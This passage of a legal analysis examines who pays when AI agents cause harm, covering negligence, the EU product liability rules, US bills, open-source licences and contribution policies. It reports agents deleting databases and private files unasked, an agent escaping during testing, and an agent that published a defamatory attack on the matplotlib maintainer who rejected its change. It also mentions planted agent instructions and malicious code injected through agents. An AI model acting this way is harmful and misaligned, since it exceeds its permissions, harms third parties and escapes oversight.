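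On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta's claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass to continue. She relied on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on one computer, and on a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong". Georgia's economic loss rule generally allows claims based on a duty that exists apart from the contract, such as the statutory ban on computer trespass.

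The ruling did not find CrowdStrike negligent. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* notes that a Georgia judge can dismiss a case at this stage only if it is certain that no claim could succeed. Judge Ellerbe still dismissed the claims of product liability and deceptive business practices. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual report filed in March 2026, said that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, was still under way. The amount at stake depends heavily on the contract. CrowdStrike argues that Delta could recover only "single-digit millions" of dollars, or less than 2% of Delta's net loss.

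Airline passengers, who like the shops had no contract with CrowdStrike, sued it for negligence and public nuisance. One passenger, whose flight from Hawaii was delayed, lost wages and had to pay for new flights and meals, according to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2025). The judge dismissed the case. CrowdStrike (2025) said in a statement that a federal law on airline deregulation blocks state-law claims related to airline services. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026 without giving reasons. The decision is therefore of little help in predicting the outcome for third parties in other industries, who would not face that obstacle but would still have to overcome the economic loss rule.

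Other customers have recovered money without a judgment. CrowdStrike made settlement offers to some of them and expected its insurance to cover the full amount, which it described as immaterial. United Airlines claimed on its own insurance, and by its account seven insurers paid and one refused, as reported in Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). After insurance, CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in outage-related expenses over two financial years. A faulty update can therefore cost the company that released it a lot of money long before a court decides who was at fault.

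### Dividing one loss

When several parties are at fault, the court usually assigns each a percentage of the blame, and the claimant's own carelessness (contributory negligence) reduces the award. The taskforce's examples include ignoring the warnings that come with an AI system and failing to step in when errors first appear. In England, contributory negligence can reduce the damages but not eliminate them.

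The rule varies between American states, which matters most when the operator is the claimant. Suppose a company in PocketOS's position sues its host over a $100,000 loss, and the court finds the company 60% at fault. In California it would recover $40,000. In Georgia it would recover nothing, because that state rejects claims from anyone at least 50% responsible.

Suppose the 300 shops sue over their $600,000 loss and overcome the economic loss rule. The court finds the booking company 50% at fault for giving the agent a powerful token and keeping no separate backup. It assigns 20% to the tool vendor, whose confirmation prompt failed, and 20% to the host, which erased the database immediately. The shops bear 10% because they ignored advice to download their bookings every day. The model developer is not liable, because the shops could not prove that better training would have prevented the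 deletion.

The shops' award is therefore $540,000. If every defendant could pay, the final division would be the same under several liability as under joint and several liability. But the booking company goes bankrupt and pays nothing. Under several liability, the vendor and the host each owe only their own share, whereas under joint and several liability the shops can collect the whole award from either one. The last column shows the result if the vendor and host then split the bankrupt company's share in proportion to their own fault, which is a common approach.

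| Party | Share of fault | Bears if everyone can pay | Bears under several liability after the bankruptcy | Bears under joint and several liability after the bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 10% | $60,000 | $360,000 | $60,000 |
| Booking company | 50% | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Tool vendor | 20% | $120,000 | $120,000 | $270,000 |
| Host | 20% | $120,000 | $120,000 | $270,000 |
| Model developer | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

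The shops recover $240,000 under several liability and $540,000 under joint and several liability. In the second case, the vendor and the host each bear 45% of the loss, although the court found each only 20% at fault. An indemnity from the booking company would not help them, because the company could not pay.

Georgia generally limits each defendant's liability to its own share of the damages. California does the same for harms such as pain and distress, but keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as these. England generally applies joint and several liability to parties responsible for the same damage.

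The choice of rule also affects whom the parties try to blame. Under several liability, a vendor saves money whenever it persuades the court to shift fault to someone else, even a bankrupt company. Under joint and several liability, the shops have a strong incentive to find a wealthy defendant with any fault. If they could prove the model developer was even 5% responsible, they could collect the entire award from it.

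## When a model or agent counts as a defective product

Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, whereas negligence depends on how the company behaved. Suppose a vendor tests its coding agent as carefully as any competitor would, and the agent still deletes a storage volume that nobody asked it to touch. A negligence claim might fail because the vendor took reasonable care, but a product liability claim could succeed if the agent was less safe than people may reasonably expect. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The damage must also be of a kind that product liability law compensates, which excludes most of a business's losses when an agent deletes its data.

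### Software as a product in the EU

Directive 2024/2853, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), sets the EU's rules from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new definition includes software, whether installed or used through the cloud. AI developers count as manufacturers, as do companies that sell someone else's agent under their own name. Open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

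Under the directive, information by itself is not a product, so a chatbot that only suggested a deletion command to a programmer might not be covered. An agent that runs the command is more clearly covered, because the European Parliament and Council describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution".

If a vendor builds an agent on another company's model, the agent is the product and the model is probably a component. The vendor is liable for defects in either. The model developer is also liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective, unless it proves that the agent's design or the vendor's instructions caused the defect. The two companies are jointly and severally liable, and national law governs what each can recover from the other. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is also liable.

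Contract terms cannot limit what a victim recovers in a defective-product claim, so the liability caps in vendors' terms of service would have no effect. An operator's carelessness also does not reduce what a vendor owes to an injured outsider, though victims' own carelessness can reduce their awards.

### Proving that an agent was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large could expect, given the product's design, its foreseeable uses and the other products that people are likely to connect to it. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so the warning in Railway's documentation would help the company less here than in a negligence case. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a machine operator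 who loses concentration. A programmer who approves the fiftieth prompt of the day without reading it is in much the same position.

A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, so a vendor could not escape liability by arguing that nobody had programmed the deletion. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Model developers could rarely use this defence for destructive commands, because OpenAI has published its own test results on such commands.

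Manufacturers are normally not liable for defects that arise after a product has reached the market. But a vendor can change an agent after release, so the directive keeps manufacturers liable for their updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, as long as they control the software. If an update in June disabled a check that had blocked deletions in May, the vendor could not defend itself by arguing that the agent was safe at launch.

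The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes one if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. Claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

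Product liability also changes what the claimant has to prove about causation. In the earlier negligence example, nobody could prove that careless training had caused a particular deletion. A product liability claimant can argue that the model's tendency to delete things unasked is the defect, in which case the defect caused every such deletion. The developer could reply that every existing model has this tendency, so the public cannot expect better.

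### Losses the directive covers

Only natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, have a right to compensation under the directive. The table shows which of their losses count.

| Loss | Covered? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | A patient gets the wrong dose after an agent deletes medication records |
| Damage to property with some private use | Yes, except to the defective product itself | An agent switches off a home freezer and the food spoils |
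| Damage to property used only for work | No | An agent ruins a workshop's machine |
| Destruction of purely private data | Yes, including the cost of recovery | An agent deletes family photos |
| Destruction of data used for work, even partly | No | An agent deletes a shop's appointment book |
| Pure economic loss | No | A shop loses sales during an outage |

The directive covers property used for both work and private life, such as a laptop, but not data used for both. The European Parliament and Council say they excluded such data to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. A victim who can restore lost data from a backup at no cost also has no loss to compensate.

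Private users could still gain a useful claim. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the new rules abolish a €500 deduction from claims for property damage. The directive could cover harm like GPT-5.6's deletions from users' home folders if the files were private, although OpenAI released that model before the new rules applied. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell agents under their own brand are liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

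### The PocketOS deletion under these rules

If the same deletion happened in the EU, and both the agent and the hosting service had reached the market after the new rules took effect, PocketOS would have no claim because it is a company and its database served a professional purpose. The rental firms' claims would fail for the same reasons. A sole trader running a rental business might qualify as a claimant, being a natural person, but the bookings would still be professional data and the lost income would be pure economic loss.

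The customers who came to collect cars were also natural persons, but if one of them paid for a taxi or a more expensive car elsewhere, that too would be pure economic loss. Although the reservations contained data about customers, the rental firm used that data to run its business, so the exclusion for professional data would almost certainly apply.

The directive does not specify whose use determines whether data counts as professional. This could matter in a case like DataTalks.Club's, where a student might regard deleted homework as private but the platform used it to run its courses. The students got their work back, so they probably had little to claim for.

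In this version of the PocketOS incident, only a person who suffered physical or psychological injury, damage to private property or loss of private data could claim under the directive. Everyone else would have to sue in contract or negligence, which the directive still allows. National rules would still restrict negligence claims for pure economic loss.

### When the new rules take effect

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date recently corrected by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

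The cut-off date for the new rules is hard to apply to agents because vendors update them constantly. An update creates a new product only if it is a substantial modification. Where no more specific safety rules apply, that means a change that creates or increases a danger and that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. An agent launched in November 2026 could therefore stay under the old rules for some time, and its vendor might dispute which update brought it under the new ones.

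Reed Smith found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law. Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany passed its law in parliament on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

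Victims can lose a claim if their country transposes the directive late, because a person generally cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. National laws will also differ. Finland will keep denying manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make it easier for claimants to rely on a presumption.

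### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Businesses could also have used these rules, so the shops might have found causation easier to prove. But national law would still have determined which losses they could recover, and the restrictions on pure economic loss would have remained.

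The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes this to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Commission also wrote in its 2025 work programme that it did not foresee an agreement on the text.

Members of the European Parliament debated on 22 October 2026 whether to revive the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right Arba Kokalari argued that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a new law that also covered testing and development. Covering those stages would fill a gap in the Product Liability Directive, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it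 into service. A developer whose unreleased agent escaped during a test, as in the Hugging Face incident, might be able to use that defence.

### Design defects in American law

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. A claimant can allege a manufacturing defect, an inadequate warning or a defective design. A design claim usually fits an agent best, because the problem is in the software that every customer receives. Under one test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under another, used in many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

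Suppose an automated check on destructive commands would cost a vendor $3 per customer each year and prevent $40 in expected losses. A claimant could argue that the check was a reasonable alternative design. If the check also blocked enough harmless work to cost each customer $200 a year, the vendor could defend leaving it out. Because the test weighs costs against benefits, it is similar to negligence, even though lawyers often call the liability strict.

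Courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was neither tangible property nor commercially distributed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the design of a chatbot app rather than the ideas in its conversations. That distinction would help someone suing over something an agent deleted, because a deletion involves no exchange of ideas.

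Product liability claims over software may still fail. The judge in Delta's case against CrowdStrike dismissed the product liability claim, and McCarty (2026), in *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI*, observes that software supplied as a service has typically been less exposed to liability than products. The economic loss rule could also bar claims from those who lost only money.

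US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a federal bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, on 29 September 2025. It would let claimants sue a developer for careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. The bill also contains a reasonable-alternative-design test, with an exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. "Design" would include fine-tuning, unexpected behaviours and the choice of training data. "Developer" is broad enough to cover tool vendors as well as the companies that train models.

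The bill would count financial injury as harm, which could help many people the EU directive leaves out. But it lists only attorneys general, individuals and groups of individuals as able to sue. A sole trader could probably claim for lost sales, but PocketOS or an incorporated shop might not be able to, even though the heading of the developer section mentions harm to a "business or consumer".

Operators would be liable as developers if they substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it, or in some cases if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Carelessly leaving a powerful access token on a machine is neither modification nor intentional misuse. Claims about what an operator let an agent access would therefore depend mainly on state negligence law.

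As of June 2026, wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* page listed no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing new AI legislation that covers company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

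Hawley has also introduced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Under the plan Hawley announced beforehand, AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. An accidental deletion by an agent with a valid token would probably not count as hacking.

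### The United Kingdom's older law

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products in the UK, and its definition of a product covers goods and electricity. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that the Act typically applies to AI only when it is part of a tangible product. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that pure software and AI supplied as a service are unlikely to count as "goods". A robot lawnmower with faulty AI would therefore fall under the Act, but a coding agent that customers download or use online probably would not. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a Court of Appeal judge similarly suggested that a disk carrying a faulty program is goods but the program alone is not.

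The Law Commission, the public body that recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing whether the product liability regime suits digital products and new technologies such as AI. Adding software to the definition of a product would not be enough to help the shops, because the Act covers damage to property only if the property is mainly for private use, and it does not cover pure economic loss.

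Northern Ireland must implement the EU directive by the same deadline as the member states, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. If an agent deletes someone's private files, a person in Belfast may therefore have a claim that a person in Liverpool does not.

### Where a missing confirmation step is a defect

Nobody confirmed the deletion of PocketOS's database. A victim with a recoverable loss could blame the model, the agent product or the host's interface.

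The missing step is hard to describe as a defect in the model, because the agent product runs the command. If the model was supplied separately, its developer could use the component maker's defence and attribute the problem to the agent's design. The claimant would do better to argue that the model was defective because it proposed an irreversible deletion during a routine repair.

The agent product is a more natural place to look for the defect, since its vendor decides which commands it can hold for approval. If the operator had turned off the approval prompts, the vendor would argue that the operator chose the risk. But vendors can foresee this, because many users turn the prompts off. A court applying the EU directive might therefore conclude that the public is entitled to expect some safeguard against irreversible commands even with the prompts off.

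An American claimant may do better to propose an automated check than a confirmation prompt as the alternative design. Few testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command, so a vendor could argue that one more prompt would probably not have prevented the damage. A prompt reserved for irreversible deletions might get more attention than one that follows fifty routine requests, but the experiment does not show how much more.

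Confirmation also works poorly at the host's API, because the agent could send the confirmation itself. Delayed deletion would be a better alternative design, and Railway already used it in its dashboard. In the EU, the claimant would first have to show that the interface is a product. The directive covers software supplied as a service but not services themselves, and a host could argue that it only rents out storage. The host's interface also doesn't become a component of the agent just because the two can connect.

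If more than one of these products is defective, the directive makes their manufacturers jointly and severally liable for a covered loss.

### Strict liability for model developers

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Senator Hawley compared agents to other products whose makers are responsible for the harm those products cause.

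One argument for strict liability is that victims may be unable to prove negligence. A shop harmed by an AI agent cannot inspect the model's training, and even if it could, it might find that everyone took reasonable care. Under negligence law, the shop would then bear a loss it could not have prevented. The developer can improve the model for every customer at once and spread the cost of compensation across its prices. EU lawmakers accepted a similar argument for products in general, calling liability without fault the only adequate way to divide the risks of modern technology fairly.

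The main objection is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot see what access other people give it. The same mistaken command might do nothing in a sandbox and cost $600,000 on a live system, even though the developer trained the model the same way. Reed and colleagues argue that placing the full burden on one party makes it liable for things it does not know about or control. They were writing about regulation rather than compensation, and Microsoft, which sells both AI agents and cloud hosting, funded their research. Their argument still applies to losses that depend mainly on an access token the developer never knew about.

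The argument that a developer doesn't control how its model is used is less persuasive when the developer also sells the agent. Anthropic trains the model behind Claude Code, designs its permission settings and measures how often users turn off the permission prompts. Even a developer that sells only a model knows that some customers will connect it to live systems, and can train the model to ask before deleting anything.

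The EU directive makes developers strictly liable, but only for defects, and the component maker's defence protects them when the fault lies in another company's design. Making them pay for every harmful action an agent takes would go beyond ordinary product liability, under which a carmaker is liable for faulty brakes but not for every crash.

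## What repository maintainers owe and what they are owed

Most of the rules on negligence, contracts and defective products assume a company with customers and an income. Many repository maintainers have neither, although thousands of companies may use their code. Maintainers can contribute to damage by running an AI agent that causes it or by accepting a harmful change that an outsider's agent wrote. An outsider's agent can also harm the project or the people who run it.

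### What a maintainer controls

In a small project, the people who can merge pull requests also publish new versions to a package registry, and many users' systems install those versions automatically.

Maintainers also set up automated workflows, which are scripts that the code host runs when something happens in the repository. One workflow might test each proposed change, and another might upload a release using a token for the registry. When an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the repository, GitHub normally gives the resulting workflow a read-only token and withholds the project's secrets. But a maintainer can choose a trigger that runs the workflow with the project's credentials. If that workflow runs the outsider's code, or passes the outsider's text to an agent that can use the credentials, the outsider may be able to publish a release without anyone merging the change.

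Many repositories now contain an instruction file for agents, often called AGENTS.md. A maintainer can use it to tell agents to run the tests, or not to propose changes without a person's approval, but nothing forces an outsider's agent to comply. If a maintainer merges a malicious edit to the file, the edit can affect the agents of everyone who works on the code.

Contribution rules set out what submitters must check and disclose. They also save time, because a maintainer can refuse a change that breaks them without first finding a fault in it. Under the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, for example, maintainers may reject work without detailed review if the submitter cannot explain and defend it. (The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system.)

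### Damage by the maintainer's own agent

A maintainer who runs an agent is its operator, and some have good reason to run one. Balter (2026), in *AI made open source fun again*, describes how agents took over the dull work on his 15-year-old WordPress plugin. He advises other maintainers to read every diff and make the decisions themselves. If a maintainer's agent deletes a package that others depend on, being unpaid does not by itself protect the maintainer from a negligence claim.

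The package's users would still have to show that the maintainer owed them a duty of care, and courts have said little about this. In *Tulip Trading v van der Laan* (2023), the English Court of Appeal found it arguable that developers of Bitcoin software owed duties to a bitcoin owner who said hackers had taken its private keys. The claimant later dropped the case, so no court decided whether the developers owed those duties. Library maintainers usually have less power over other people's property than the claimant said the Bitcoin developers had, because users can keep an old version of a library or maintain their own copy.

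In the United States, the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects unpaid volunteers of nonprofit organisations from many claims for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence. It does not protect the organisation itself. The Act probably does not cover a maintainer who runs a personal project without an organisation.

### What the MIT and Apache licences disclaim

Open-source licences give maintainers everyday protection from liability. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences supply code "as is", without a warranty. Under the MIT licence, authors and copyright holders accept no liability for claims connected with the software, "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". The Apache licence also excludes contributors' liability for negligence, except where the law requires otherwise, such as for "deliberate and grossly negligent acts".

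These terms can bind people who take the code under the licence. If the booking company uses a faulty library, the disclaimer gives the maintainer a strong defence against any claim the company makes. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act restricts disclaimers of negligence mainly for business liability, so a hobbyist's disclaimer faces fewer legal limits than a company's.

The shops never accepted the licence, so it doesn't bind them. It may still weaken their case. In claims for pure economic loss, English courts look for a voluntary assumption of responsibility, and the licence is evidence that the maintainer did not assume responsibility for the code.

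The disclaimers also cover only claims connected with the licensed software. Suppose a university lends a project a server for building its releases, and the maintainer's agent deletes other researchers' files to free up space. The licence on the project's code would do little to protect the maintainer from the university's claim.

The disclaimers also protect outsiders. Under the Apache licence, anyone whose change the project has accepted is a contributor, so the licence protects the operator of an agent that wrote a harmful change. GitHub's terms have a similar effect for other licences, because they place contributions under the repository's licence by default. The maintainer therefore receives the outsider's code without a warranty, just as users receive the maintainer's.

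One clause in the Apache licence benefits maintainers. A company that redistributes the code may sell its own warranty or support, but it must then indemnify the other contributors against any liability that results from doing so.

### Open source in EU law

The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts open-source software unless it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository is not in itself commercial, but charging for the software is. Supplying it in exchange for personal data is also commercial, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a tool vendor builds a volunteer's library into an agent that it sells, the vendor, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the library.

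The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law, sets security requirements for products that contain software but does not determine who compensates a victim. It applies lighter duties to "open-source software stewards", organisations that give sustained support to particular open-source software intended for commercial use and keep it viable. The foundation behind a popular library could be one. Stewards must be legal persons, such as foundations or companies, so individual volunteers do not qualify.

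Stewards must document a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. If they take part in development, they must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must also report severe security incidents on the systems they provide to developers, which could include a stranger tricking an agent into planting malicious code on a build server. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules. The article on stewards applies from 11 December 2027.

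In return, the Act requires a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component to report it to whoever maintains the component, and to share the fix if it has written one. The manufacturer does not have to pay for the maintainer's work.

### Rules for contributions written with AI

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the kernel's policy to a meeting in late 2025, where maintainers considered human accountability non-negotiable, did not welcome purely machine-generated submissions and wanted contributors to disclose their tools. The resulting document, *AI Coding Assistants*, bars agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies their right to submit the code. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant that finds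 a bug "must never send anything itself".

Disclosure caused more disagreement. The same document asked for an "Assisted-by" tag on changes made with AI. In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton argued for dropping the tag, partly because not everyone used it. Greg KH (2026), in a reply to *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, said the project should get people to follow the rule. The document still asked for the tag in September, but Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported in October that Layton's side had won. The tag was gone from the document by early November.

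Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a change, but that information now belongs in the cover letter, the message that accompanies a set of changes. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused a later defect. The mailing lists keep the cover letters, so an investigator could often still find out, but it would take more work than reading a tag. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes banning AI coding tools, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

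The table compares the kernel's rules with those of LLVM (a collection of tools for building compilers), Gentoo (a version of Linux), and curl (a program for transferring data).

| Project | AI-assisted code | What the submitter must do | Disclosure | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Allowed | Review all of it and sign off personally | In the cover letter | Submitter, in full |
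| LLVM | Allowed, except for tasks reserved for newcomers | Read all of it before asking anyone else to review it | Label substantial AI-generated content | Contributor, in full |
| Gentoo | Banned since April 2024 | Write the contribution without AI and sign off personally | None, because of the ban | No special rule |
| curl | Allowed | Check its quality and the right to submit it | Required when AI found a problem reported to the project | Contributor, for the right to submit the code |

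LLVM has the strictest rules on autonomous agents among the projects that allow AI. It prohibits agents from acting in its shared spaces, including by posting comments, without a person's approval. Gentoo's council banned contributions made with AI, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The ban does not cover the outside programs that Gentoo packages, so its users may still run code that an agent wrote.

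None of these projects makes the maintainer responsible for an outsider's AI-written change. But their rules are mainly conditions for getting code accepted. The kernel's sign-off certifies where the code came from and that the submitter may license it, but does not guarantee that the code works. A submitter who ignores the rules may lose access to the project or the maintainers' trust, but has not promised to pay for any damage the code causes.

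### Whether merging transfers responsibility

Suppose an outsider's agent proposes a faster version of a function in a database library. In rare cases, the new version deletes a table instead of renaming it. The agent's operator never reads the change. A volunteer maintainer reads it but misses the fault and merges the change. A booking company's systems then install the new version automatically and lose the appointments of the shops it serves.

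There is a serious argument for holding the maintainer responsible. The maintainer knows the code better than the outsider who ran the agent, and was free to refuse the change, since nothing enters the release without a maintainer's approval. Users install the release because they trust the project, and may never have heard of the outsider.

Even refusing an agent's changes takes time. If an agent sends 20 changes a week and each takes half an hour to check, the maintainer loses ten hours a week, while the operator may have spent only a few dollars. According to the Linux kernel's document on AI assistants, maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for security reports after a flood of poor ones, many written with AI.

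Maintainers who review agents' code lose human connection as well as time. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among fifteen maintainers at the EuroPython conference that kept returning to this loss. Reviewing a beginner's poor first attempt can still be worthwhile because the beginner may become a colleague. Reviewing code from an outsider's agent offers no such return, and it brings in no income with which the maintainer could pay damages or buy insurance.

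In negligence law, the merge would probably not release the operator from liability, because the operator's agent asked for it, making it a foreseeable event that doesn't break the chain of causation. A court could find the operator, the maintainer and the booking company all careless. It would ask what a reasonable reviewer would have noticed, and the maintainer could argue in their defence that they read the change. The booking company would have to explain why it put a new version of a free library into a live system without testing it.

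The argument that review burdens volunteers has limits, because many maintainers are paid. Companies employ many of the people who review kernel code, and an employer can buy insurance and may be vicariously liable for a careless review. Even an unpaid maintainer chooses whether to merge agents' changes unread, or to let an agent that reads strangers' messages use a publishing token. A maintainer who merges a change is therefore better seen as responsible for their own review, while the operator remains responsible for sending the change.

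### The matplotlib incident

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He told his story in four blog posts, starting with The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month, and many actuaries use it in their jobs, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. After a surge of poor contributions from coding agents, the project began to require a person in the loop who could show they understood the change.

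In February 2026, MJ Rathbun, the agent whose personal attack Yao analyses, proposed a change to make matplotlib faster, and Shambaugh closed the request. Shambaugh explained in his second post that he had prepared the task for new programmers to learn from, and that describing and measuring the improvement had taken him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to merge.

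The agent responded with a blog post that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and insecurity. The agent had researched his past contributions and personal information, and its post presented invented details as fact. According to Longterm Wiki, the post appeared within about 40 minutes of the rejection. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident that included quotations an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew it.

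The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh's fourth post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, quotes the explanation at length. When the agent reported comments on its contributions, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they reacted to the criticism only by telling the agent to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack.

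The agent also had a personality file that it could edit. The file contained instructions not to "stand down" when the agent was right and not to let anyone intimidate it, but also not to be an "asshole". The operator did not know when some of the combative lines had been added.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was only pretending to be an agent. In his third post on The Shamblog, he cites activity records showing that the agent worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours in. That makes it unlikely that a person did everything by hand, but the operator could still have sent instructions during those hours. Better evidence may no longer exist. The operator deleted the agent's machines, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is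 This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*

Shambaugh thinks the agent's exact degree of autonomy is unimportant to the wider threat. It would matter more in court, because an operator who ordered the attack acted deliberately, while one who left the agent unsupervised was at most careless. If Shambaugh sued for defamation in the United States, he would have to identify false statements of fact, which would be harder because much of the post was opinion about his motives. He would also have to show that the operator was at least negligent, and the operator's instruction to respond without asking would help him do so.

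The operator had run the agent on an isolated machine to protect their own personal data, but this did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish anything. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator's apology, quoted by The Decoder, began with "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". Shambaugh has called for rules that make operators liable, make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce both.

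### What a code host can do

GitHub's terms of service already assign responsibility for an account like MJ Rathbun's. They prohibit bots from registering accounts, but allow a "machine account" if a person sets it up and accepts the terms for it. The account's owner is ultimately responsible for what the machine does. GitHub can suspend an account that breaks its rules, including its ban on harassment.

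GitHub's terms are less helpful to a maintainer who wants compensation. Under them, users release GitHub from claims over disputes with other users. Section 230, a federal law, also generally protects American hosts from liability for what their users publish. To sue an anonymous operator, a maintainer might first have to ask a court to order GitHub to hand over the account's details, which may be only an email address and some connection records.

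GitHub's tools are better at prevention. Maintainers can:

- require a review before anyone merges a change
- hold workflows from first-time contributors until a maintainer approves them
- block an account or lock a discussion
- temporarily limit comments and proposals to people who have contributed before
- turn pull requests off, or accept them only from collaborators

Accepting pull requests only from collaborators would have stopped MJ Rathbun's proposal, but it would also have shut out the new programmers Shambaugh had prepared the task for.

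## Which liability rule gives each party a reason to take care

A precaution such as closing a project to newcomers can cost more than the harm it prevents. Economists who study accidents therefore look for the rule with the lowest social cost, the parties' total spending on precautions plus the expected loss that remains. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) writes this as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm if one happens.

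### The cheapest set of precautions

Suppose an operator's agent has a 2% chance each year of deleting data and costing third parties $1,000,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. Four parties can each take one precaution. The figures are invented and are per operator per year.

| Party | Precaution | Cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Give the agent a narrow credential | $2,000 | Halves the chance of a loss |
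| Tool vendor | Hold destructive commands for confirmation | $400 | Cuts the chance to 40% of what it was |
| Infrastructure host | Delay deletions | $100 | Cuts the size of the loss to 10% |
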